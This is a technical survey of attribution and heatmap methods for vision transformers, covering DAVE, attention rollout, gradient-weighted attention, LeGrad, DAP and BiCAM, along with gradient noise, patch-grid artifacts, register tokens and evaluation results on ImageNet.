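# Distribution-aware attribution methods for vision transformers

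## Vision transformers, attribution maps and the role of a distribution

An attribution method scores each pixel, or each small square of pixels, in an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. They can then check whether a model that labels a picture "ambulance" relies on the vehicle or on the road behind it. This check matters most where a right answer for the wrong reason is dangerous, as in medical diagnosis or driving.

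Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, have made good attribution maps harder to produce. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., ICML 2026) describes a choice between pixel-level maps that are unstable and patch-level maps that are too coarse to show detail. Its method, "Distribution-aware Attribution via ViT Gradient Decomposition", averages over many altered copies of the image. Other methods also compute their scores from a distribution of inputs, but they use reference images that represent the absence of content, or plausible fillings for regions that the method has removed.

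### One image through ViT-B/16

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. ViT-B/16, their "Base" model with patches of 16×16 pixels, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The model cuts the photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix, the same one for every patch, maps those numbers to a token, a vector that also has 768 entries. This step is called the patch embedding. The model then puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Its starting value is learned in training and does not depend on the image. The model also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens,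 because the later layers would otherwise have no information about the order of the patches.

Twelve blocks of the same form come next. In each block the tokens first exchange information through self-attention. The model multiplies the token matrix $X$ by three learned matrices to obtain queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

$$A(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=A(X)\,V.$$

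Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights used to sum the values of all 197 tokens into the output for token $i$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides the results by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. ViT-B runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each on vectors of length $d_h=64$, and another learned matrix merges their outputs. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ in *Attention Is All You Need* because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. Gradient-based attribution methods backpropagate through the same softmax.

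After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token by itself, widening it from 768 to 3,072 entries and narrowing it again. Between the two layers sits the GELU function, $\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero, so $\Phi(x)$ works as a gate. Before both steps the model applies LayerNorm: for each token it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Residual connections add the input of each step to its output. With MSA for multi-head self-attention, LN for LayerNorm and MLP for the two-layer network, a whole block is

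$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)),\qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

After the last block, the model normalizes the class token and multiplies it by a final matrix. With 1,000 classes, this yields 1,000 logits, one score per class, which a softmax can turn into probabilities. The patch tokens are not used directly in this step, so a pixel can affect a logit only if its information reaches the class token through attention.

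The attention weights, the standard deviations in LayerNorm and the GELU gates all depend on the image. When they are held at their values for a particular image, the model only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds constants. DAVE starts from this observation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also note that the architecture encodes little about images. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture, so when an object shifts, their layers' responses shift with it. Attention layers lack this property. Shifting the photograph by five pixels changes the contents of every patch, and the model has to have learned from data that the object is still the same.

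### The data and the model families

Most experiments on these methods use ImageNet, the image collection behind a recognition contest that, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, recount, ran every year from 2010. The usual version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. Its official bounding boxes, rectangles around the labelled objects, later became useful for localization tests. Four families of models recur:

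- ViT: Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on labelled images, first on a large collection such as ImageNet-21k (14 million images) or Google's in-house JFT (303 million), and then on the target dataset.
- DeiT: Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the ViT-B architecture but trained it on ImageNet-1k alone, reaching 81.8% accuracy at 224×224 without help from a teacher network.
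- DeiT-III: Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, revised the supervised training recipe, with simple alterations of the training images (turning them grey, blurring them, or solarizing them, which distorts the colours strongly).
- DINO: Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers without any labels, by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of another version of itself.

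DINO is trained without labels, so it has no class logits to explain. To produce them, researchers freeze the model and train a single linear layer on top. Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet this way, using 8×8 patches according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). Wróbel and colleagues used 16×16 patches and trained their own linear layer on the class token, so the logit they explain depends partly on their own training.

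The four models share nearly the same architecture at the Base size, so when an attribution method does well on DeiT-III and poorly on DINO, the likely cause is how the models were trained.

### What an attribution map asserts

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of a chosen class, where $x$ is the list of $d$ input numbers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution as a vector $\phi$ whose entry $\phi_i$ is the signed contribution of input $i$. A positive score marks the input as raising the logit, and a negative score marks it as evidence against the class. Summing the scores for a pixel's three colour channels gives one score per pixel. A patch-level method gives only 196 scores, which Wróbel and colleagues interpolate to 224×224 before comparing them with pixel-level maps.

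An attribution map always applies to a particular model, image and class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". A faithful map highlights the regions the classifier relies on, which may lie outside the object. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, the highest scores fall on the water. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some chosen reference, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

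How large should the scores be? One common requirement is completeness,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)-f(x'),$$

where $x'$ is a reference input that stands for absent information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for this role. Completeness turns the scores into shares of a definite quantity, the difference that the image makes to the logit compared with the reference. It does not settle how to divide that quantity, and very different maps can all satisfy it.

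Of the quantities used to build attribution maps, the input gradient takes the least computation, requiring only one backward pass through the network. It consists of the derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of the logit with respect to each input. Each derivative measures sensitivity, or how fast the logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives the Input×Gradient map, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

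Consider a "classifier" with two pixels and the linear logit $f(x_1,x_2)=4x_1-2x_2+1$, at the image $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The logit is 2 and the gradient is $(4,-2)$. Input×Gradient gives $(2,-1)$, which sums to 1, exactly $f(0.5,0.5)-f(0,0)$. So completeness holds relative to a black image, and the constant 1 belongs to neither pixel. Now make the first pixel black. Its gradient is still 4, but its Input×Gradient score is zero, as it would be for any black pixel, even in a model that identifies penguins by their black backs. (Where preprocessing shifts the pixel values so that zero means mid-grey, grey pixels get the zero instead.)

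Attribution is easy for linear models, but Input×Gradient fails even on a product of two inputs. In Sarpong and Commey's running example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, both derivatives equal 1, so both scores equal 1 and sum to 2, although the logit is only 1. Transformers contain many such products, because attention weights and the values they multiply both depend on the image.

DAVE keeps the form of Input×Gradient but multiplies the pixels by a substitute for the gradient. It does not guarantee completeness either. In a talk on the method, Schiele, Tabor and colleagues list as an open problem that the map still leaves out the contributions of the bias terms, the constants that a network's layers add regardless of their input. The 1 in the two-pixel example was such a constant. A vision transformer has constants in every block, and its position embeddings and the starting value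 of its class token also do not come from any pixel.

### Three kinds of distribution in a method, and another in its tests

The methods described so far use one image and at most one reference. Each choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a method can instead average over many images or many references.

An attribution method can average over altered copies of the image. It draws the copies from a local sampling distribution, computes a gradient or a similar quantity for each, undoes any rotation or shift so that the results line up, and takes the mean. DAVE makes 50 copies. It rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, shifts it by up to a tenth of its size, flips it half of the time and adds random noise. The aim is to find which parts of the model's processing of the image stay the same under changes that don't affect its content.

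An attribution method can use a distribution to average over reference inputs. The attribution depends on which reference the image is compared with, as the function $x_1x_2$ shows at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan) accumulates gradients along a straight line from the reference to the image. From the reference $(0,0)$ it gives the two pixels $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. From $(1,0)$ it gives $(0,1)$, because only the second pixel changes. Sarpong and Commey count both answers as valid, each for its own comparison. Drawing references from the training images means that the image is compared with those images instead of a black one.

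Or it can average over plausible contents for a removed region. Suppose the two pixels are always equal in the data, and someone hides the second one to see how much it matters. Filling the gap with zero produces the image $(1,0)$, which never occurs, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Filling it with what the visible pixel implies gives $(1,1)$ again, and the output does not move at all. In general the second procedure computes

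$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right],$$

the expected output given the visible pixels $S$. A method may also fill the gap with pieces of randomly drawn reference images, and then the difference from a reference distribution becomes thin. What separates the two is whether the filling depends on what is still visible.

In DAVE's name, "distribution-aware" refers to a distribution of altered copies of one image, over which Wróbel and colleagues take an expectation. The copies are made with small spatial transformations and noise. The algorithm takes the image, the class, the number of samples and the settings for transformations and noise. It uses no training images and fits no model of the training data. To justify the range of rotations, Wróbel and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities change as 6,000 ImageNet validation images are rotated, and found smaller changes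 within 20 degrees. This checks the model's output, which can remain stable even when the input has become unusual. DeiT-III's training recipe, for instance, flips images at random but includes no rotations, so the flipped copies resemble images used in training but the rotated ones mostly do not.

A reader who takes "distribution-aware" to mean "stays within the data distribution" will therefore expect something that DAVE does not offer. The label would also fit a method that averages over training images as references, or one that fills holes in an image with realistic content. These two methods may produce different maps of the same prediction without either being mistaken. Attribution methods often disagree anyway. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same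 prediction was below 0.5.

Distributions also matter when researchers test attribution maps. An image is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data, but many test images don't resemble it. In their deletion test, Wróbel and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and record the class probability after each step. A photograph with half its pixels set to zero resembles very little in ImageNet, so a drop in the probability may come from the lost evidence or simply from the image being unlike the training data.

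## Why pixel gradients are noisy and show the patch grid

Each entry of the input gradient measures how sensitive the model's output is to a change in one pixel alone. Real photographs almost never differ in only one pixel, so the gradient describes the model's behavior on images slightly unlike its training data. On a vision transformer, the resulting heatmap typically shows scattered bright pixels and a regular grid of squares 16 pixels wide.

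Training leaves most of the gradient undetermined, which accounts for some of the scatter. The grid comes largely from the patch embedding, which applies the same weights in every block of pixels. Some background tokens also grow very large and draw attention away from the object, which spoils attention maps and may affect pixel maps too. (Operator variation, the part of the gradient that DAVE discards, is a further source of noise.)

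### Gradients that training leaves free

Training compares a model's outputs with the labels of the training images, and normally puts no direct constraint on gradients. Suppose that every input consists of two numbers and that $x_2=0$ in all the data. The functions

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1,\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10x_2$$

then agree on every data point, so no training, validation or test score can tell them apart. Their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$. A gradient map of $g$ marks the second input as ten times as important as the first, although it never varies. Input×Gradient hides the problem here, but only because $x_2$ happens to be zero. If the data lie on $x_2=1$ instead, and $g=x_1+10(x_2-1)$, the constant second input gets a score of 10.

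Images leave far more room for this. Most settings of 150,528 pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin part of the space. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned the freedom into a theorem. They assume that the data lie on a surface of dimension $d$ inside an input space of much larger dimension $D$. Take any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target heatmap $h^t$. A second classifier then exists that gives the same output everywhere on the surface, and whose gradient $h$ satisfies

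$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i-h^t_i\right)^2\le\frac{d}{D}.$$

The proof splits the gradient into $d$ components along the surface and $D-d$ components pointing away from it. The outputs on the data determine the components along the surface, and the rest can be chosen freely. The free components add nothing to the sum, and each fixed component adds at most 1 when both maps are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. If photographs of 224×224 pixels had 1,500 independent directions of variation, the error would be at most about 0.01.

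In the simplest application, a bank decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can now add $1000\times(0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{tax})$ to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so gradient and Input×Gradient maps now highlight the applicant's finances and assign very little importance to gender.

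Anders and colleagues did the same to image classifiers. They trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while producing attribution maps shaped like the number 42. On small images of clothing, animals and vehicles, the maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The same manipulated network produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. These were convolutional networks, but the theorem does not depend on architecture.

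The theorem shows how much of the gradient training leaves undetermined, but not what values those components take in an ordinary ImageNet model, which nobody has manipulated in this way. Anders and colleagues suggest that the values are more or less random and account for much of the noise people see. To test this, they projected each gradient onto the directions along the data surface, which they estimated from neighbouring training images or with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The projected maps were much less noisy, and those of the manipulated networks again resembled those of the originals. The second result is stronger evidence, because projecting almost any vector onto the directions in which natural images vary would make it look smoother, whatever the source of the noise. The method is also slow, taking about 48 hours on four graphics processors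 for CIFAR10, whose images measure only 32×32 pixels.

One can object that behaviour off the data is still behaviour of the model. If a faulty sensor delivers $x_2=0.1$, the output of $g$ rises by 1 while that of $f$ does not change, so the gradient of $g$ reflected a real sensitivity. The alteration to the bank's classifier would likewise move the score of an applicant who paid tax at a rate of 0.39 by ten times their income. In vision, attackers exploit such sensitivities with adversarial patches, small image regions altered to cause a wrong answer. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compared gradient maps before and after such attacks. The maps stayed similar on a ResNet, a common convolutional network, but on DeiT the adversarial patch changed the map by drawing more attention to itself.

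The reply is correct about what a gradient is, and it matters a good deal for understanding how a model could fail. But the off-data components are mostly noise for the narrower question of which parts of a particular photograph led to "ambulance".

### The pattern from the patch embedding

The grid has a more mechanical origin. Write $x_k$ for the 768 numbers in patch $k$, $E$ for the matrix of the patch embedding, and $\delta_k$ for the derivative of the logit with respect to the token that $E$ produces. The chain rule gives

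$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=E^\top\delta_k .$$

The vector $\delta_k$ varies across patches and images, but $E$ is fixed. A pixel's gradient is the product of $\delta_k$ with the column of $E$ for that pixel's position inside its patch. If the columns for the corner pixels have small norms, the corners will tend to be faint in all 196 patches, whatever the photograph shows. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border also belong to different tokens, so the map can change abruptly there.

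A one-dimensional example shows how the patch grid appears in the gradient. Suppose each patch has two pixels $a$ and $b$, its token is $3a+b$, and the logit is the sum of all tokens. The gradient is then $3,1,3,1,\dots$ for every image, including a blank one.

Convolutional networks have the same problem wherever they shrink the image. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter that moves two pixels at a time over a blank image. Three of its weights are 1 and the last is −1, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 elsewhere. The patch embedding works like a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces a similar checkerboard to max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block. The pattern appeared even in an untrained ResNet,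 so it comes from the architecture rather than from training.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared a ViT-B/16 with two ResNets on maps of how strongly each pixel of a training image influences a test prediction. These maps are gradients of an influence score rather than a logit, but they pass back through the same patch embedding. The transformer's maps consistently showed a patchwise structure, even after averaging over 20 noisy copies. The paper attributes this to the patch size limiting the map's resolution. That goes too far for ViT-B/16, where a patch of 768 numbers becomes a token of 768 entries, so $E^\top\delta_k$ can in principle vary freely from one pixel to the next, although every patch uses the same weights.

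Wróbel and colleagues also find a grid in maps of the effective transformation after removing operator variation. They attribute the grid to both attention and the patch embedding, and point to patch-grid artifacts in maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Calling the grid an "artifact" is debatable, because if the weights for corner pixels are small, the model does depend less on those pixels. Herdt and colleagues met this problem when they removed the checkerboard from the gradients of ResNets. They used a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower score is better. Smoothing the gradients made the score 16.2% worse, averaged over models and layers. A related way of removing the checkerboard also worsened the score, and they suggest this is probably because some pixels really do count more in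 the original network. Wróbel and colleagues take a similar view of the grid in transformers. They consider it part of the model's behaviour, but one that reveals little about any one prediction because it hardly changes between images.

Blocky maps can also come from enlarging a coarse feature grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined Grad-CAM maps, which use the last grid of features in a network, on three transformers that progressively shrink their feature grid. The last grid is only 7×7, so enlarging it to 224×224 produces blocks 32 pixels wide. The block edges come from this grid, not from the patch embedding.

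### Background tokens with very large norms

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that DINOv2 gave much messier attention maps than its predecessor, DINO. In the largest version of DINOv2, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the rest. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

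To find out what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. These models predicted a patch's position with 41.7% accuracy from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% from an outlier. However, they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from a single outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the transformer recognizes patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. To prevent this, they added register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the transformer discards at the end. Models trained with registers had no outliers and lost almost no accuracy.

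The class token attends strongly to the outliers, which is a problem for attribution. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that consistently receives a large share of attention across layers. When a patch of empty sky becomes a sink, an attention map highlights the sky, even though the information the class token gets from that patch came from elsewhere in the picture.

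Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the mechanism in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Fewer than ten neurons in the two-layer network of layer 6 fire strongly at the outlier positions, and the attention sinks appear right afterwards. The researchers could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the activations of such neurons to other positions. Moving the outliers into an extra blank token cleaned the attention maps without retraining. Switching the neurons off reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere.

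In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2, but also found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and none in DINO or the two smaller DINOv2 models. In DINOv2-Large, they saw strong peaks in the attention map at tokens of ordinary norm, so attention peaks and high-norm outliers don't always coincide. They consider the cause of the outliers an open question.

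Baxevanakis and colleagues find no real outliers in DINOv2-Small, which casts doubt on a newer result from that model. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue that outliers mainly carry background texture and matter little. Disrupting the features extracted from outliers changed the model's representations by 0.31%, against 48.17% for features from registers. But they counted the top 2.37% of tokens by norm as outliers, and these may just be ordinary tokens with larger norms.

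Registers do not make attention maps trustworthy either. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), Lappe and Giese let the class token of DINOv2 read only from patches, or only from registers, in the last attention layer. The patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones, and in the largest the registers came closer. For one image, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. The attention map over the patches looked clean, but it described a minor part of the computation. Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers, but the developers of DINOv3 adopted them after comparing alternatives, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

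These experiments concern attention and token features, and the effect of outlier tokens on pixel gradients is harder to predict. Backpropagation continues through an outlier token to all the patches that supplied its content, so the sky pixels don't automatically receive high attribution. LayerNorm also divides each token by its standard deviation, so a token ten times as long passes back a gradient roughly ten times smaller. But the sky pixels also influence whether their token becomes an outlier, and an abrupt change of that kind could make the gradient large at those pixels. Outlier tokens more clearly affect methods that read attention weights directly.

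### What averaging over inputs can remove

Averaging over noisy copies removes an off-data gradient only if the gradient fluctuates. For $g=x_1+10x_2$ it is $(1,10)$ everywhere, so the mean over any number of copies is still $(1,10)$. Compare $r(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.1\sin(100x_2)$, which also agrees with $f$ on the data and also has the gradient $(1,10)$ there. If Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x_2$, the second component averages to

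$$\mathbb{E}\left[10\cos(100\varepsilon)\right]=10\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2},$$

which is below 0.0001 for $\sigma=0.05$. A real network presumably has components of both sorts, so averaging thins out the speckle and leaves the steady slopes. The noisy copies themselves lie off the line $x_2=0$, which means that the average still describes behaviour near the data and not on them.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image does little to remove the patch grid, because the patch borders and weights stay in the same place in every copy. Shifting the image moves its content relative to the patches, so realigning the gradients from shifted copies and averaging them can cancel the grid.

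Shifting the image can also help with outlier tokens. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* that artifacts in the token features do not move by the same amount as the image. They shifted and flipped each image, realigned the features and averaged them. Ten versions were enough to give much cleaner feature maps, even in models whose artifact tokens have unusually small norms. Averaging may help attribution maps less, because it spreads positive scores out without reducing their total. For example, if a false score of 10 lands on a different sky patch in each of five copies, each of those five patches has a score of 2 after averaging.

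Averaging also doesn't change the model. In a large model that gathers its information in a few storage tokens, the class token still attends to those tokens for every copy of the input, so an averaged map of its attention to the patches still misses most of the information that reaches the output.

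## Patch-level maps built from attention and gradients

Attribution methods can avoid the noise and grid pattern of pixel gradients by scoring patches instead of pixels. They give each token a score, arrange the scores by patch position, and upsample the resulting map. The calculation leaves out the patch embedding and its fixed weights. Most of these methods start from the attention matrices and use the attention weights, the gradient of a class score with respect to those weights, or both.

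### Attention rollout

By the last layer, every token mixes content from many patches, so the last layer's attention weights alone reveal little about the input. To trace the mixture back, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. They average the attention matrix $A_l$ of each layer over its heads and add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection:

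$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12A_l+\tfrac12I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1 .$$

The product sums over all paths from a patch to the class token, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The class token's row is the attribution map.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token, a patch showing a dog and a patch showing a cat. Let the first layer's attention, before and after adding the identity, be

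$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer only the class token's row matters. If it is $(0.2,0.4,0.4)$, it becomes $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$, and the rollout is

$$0.6\,(0.6,0.3,0.1)+0.2\,(0.1,0.8,0.1)+0.2\,(0.1,0.1,0.8)=(0.40,\,0.36,\,0.24).$$

The dog patch scores 0.36 and the cat patch 0.24. This calculation does not use the rows of the classifier matrix that produce the "dog" and "cat" logits. The map is therefore the same for both classes, and replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers would not change it.

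Rollout also ignores the value vectors. If the dog patch had a value vector of zero in both layers, it would contribute nothing to the class token, but rollout would still give it a score of 0.36.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. In a small transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, against 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a pretrained sentiment model, where they compared with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as a fairly direct readout of how the model routes information to the class token. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes the map to explain one particular class.

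### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. For a chosen class they compute two matrices per head and layer. One is $\nabla A_l$, the gradient of the class output with respect to each attention weight. The other is $R_l$, a relevance score for each weight, which they obtain by redistributing the output backward through the layers. They combine the two as

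$$\bar A_l=I+\mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A_l\odot R_l)^+\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. They then multiply the matrices across layers, as in rollout, and read off the class token's row.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) later introduced a simpler version. This version replaces $R_l$ with the attention weights, so it needs only one ordinary backward pass (Šula, 2026, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*). Later papers call it TransMM or CheferCAM.

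In the dog and cat example, suppose the class is "dog" and the gradient for the class token's attention in the second layer is 2 at the dog patch and −1 at the cat patch. More attention to the dog would raise the "dog" logit, and more attention to the cat would lower it. Multiplying the gradients by the attention weights of 0.4 gives 0.8 and −0.4, and setting the negative value to zero leaves scores of 0.8 and 0. If the gradients for "cat" are swapped between the two patches, the scores for that class are 0 and 0.8.

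Chefer and colleagues tested their first method on a ViT-B with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a deletion test that masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.03 for their method and 20.05 for rollout (lower is better). They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. The mean intersection over union (the area shared by map and object, divided by the total area they cover) was 61.95% for their method and 55.42% for rollout. Their method reached 59.93% with the last layer alone, so multiplying across layers added only about two points.

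Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, dropped the attention weights and kept only their gradients. After each layer $l$ they average all tokens, apply the classifier to the average and call the resulting class score $s^l$. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $n$ patches, patch $j$ receives

$$E_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,j}}\right)^+ .$$

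LeGrad combines layers by adding rather than multiplying them, so it runs faster than CheferCAM, processing 96 images per second on a ViT-B/16 against CheferCAM's 21. It is also less affected by attention sinks in the background. Bousselham and colleagues found that CheferCAM, which multiplies by the attention weights, often highlights these sinks.

The drawback is that the gradient measures the effect more attention would have, however little attention the patch received. In the example, the dog patch could have a gradient of 2 even if the class token gave it a weight of 0.001. The scores $s^l$ are also only indirectly related to the prediction, since the classifier learned to use the output of the last layer, not averages from earlier ones.

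On OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, LeGrad reached an intersection over union of 58.66% on the same outlined images, compared with 47.47% for CheferCAM and 40.64% for rollout. The gap was much wider on OpenImagesV7, which has thousands of object classes: LeGrad scored 48.38% and CheferCAM 5.87%. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Bousselham and colleagues scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and threshold it at 0.5, so a single very bright background patch can push everything else below the threshold. When they masked the highest-scoring regions first, a test that depends only on the order of the scores, LeGrad's lead was smaller (15.06 against 18.66, where lower is better).

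### The 2026 methods

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) adds class information from Grad-CAM to rollout. Grad-CAM scores each patch by its features, weighted by their average gradient. The paper's method, DAP, scales these scores to between 0 and 1, gives the class token a score of 1, and calls the result $d$. In every layer, it multiplies the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ by $d_id_j$, rescales each row to sum to one, and then proceeds as rollout does. Jo and colleagues point out that the rescaling cancels $d_i$, because it is the same throughout row $i$. DAP is therefore a rollout in which patches with low Grad-CAM scores contribute little to other tokens.

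They compared several methods on 800 ImageNet images. These are their results for ViT-B, including AGCAM, a 2024 method by Leem and Seo that combines attention with class gradients:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 |
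| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 |
| AGCAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 |

Insertion runs the deletion test in reverse, returning the highest-scoring regions to the image first. Class sensitivity compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. (The formula in the paper, $1-\rho/2$ with $\rho$ the rank correlation, would give 0.5 for identical maps, so the zero for rollout suggests that Jo and colleagues computed $(1-\rho)/2$.)

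DAP clearly improves on rollout but barely improves on Grad-CAM, which supplies its class information. When Jo and colleagues ran plain rollout and multiplied the result by the Grad-CAM scores once, at the end, class sensitivity was 0.252, almost the same as DAP's. On the smallest model, ViT-T, DAP did worse than plain rollout in both deletion and insertion.

The method by Chefer and colleagues has surprisingly low class sensitivity, given that they designed it to separate classes. This may not be a fault. For a photograph of a terrier, for example, the runner-up class is often another breed of dog, in which case the maps for the two classes should look alike.

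BiCAM (Su and Luo, 2026, *What Helps—and What Hurts*) multiplies the class token's attention to each patch by the corresponding gradient, as TransMM does, but keeps the negative products as evidence against the class. It then adds the results over the last two thirds of the layers. In the example, the "dog" map would give the cat patch about −0.4 instead of 0, although BiCAM also evens out the attention weights somewhat, which changes the exact number. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" was the reverse. Su and Luo caution that a negative score refers to very small changes in the token features and does not mean that the class score would rise if the zebra were removed.

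To measure faithfulness, they removed the 196 patches one by one, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.3824, AGCAM 0.3691 and rollout 0.2685. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from removing the least important patches first (0.5478 against 0.5298). AGCAM was slightly better when the most important were removed first. This is roughly what one would expect, since BiCAM keeps negative scores, which rank patches that other methods set to zero. BiCAM's maps also covered much more of the image than AGCAM's and were less precise in locating the object (0.59 against 0.83).

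Su and Luo chose their settings using VOC 2012 images, on which including all layers or evening out the attention further gave higher faithfulness but much worse localization.

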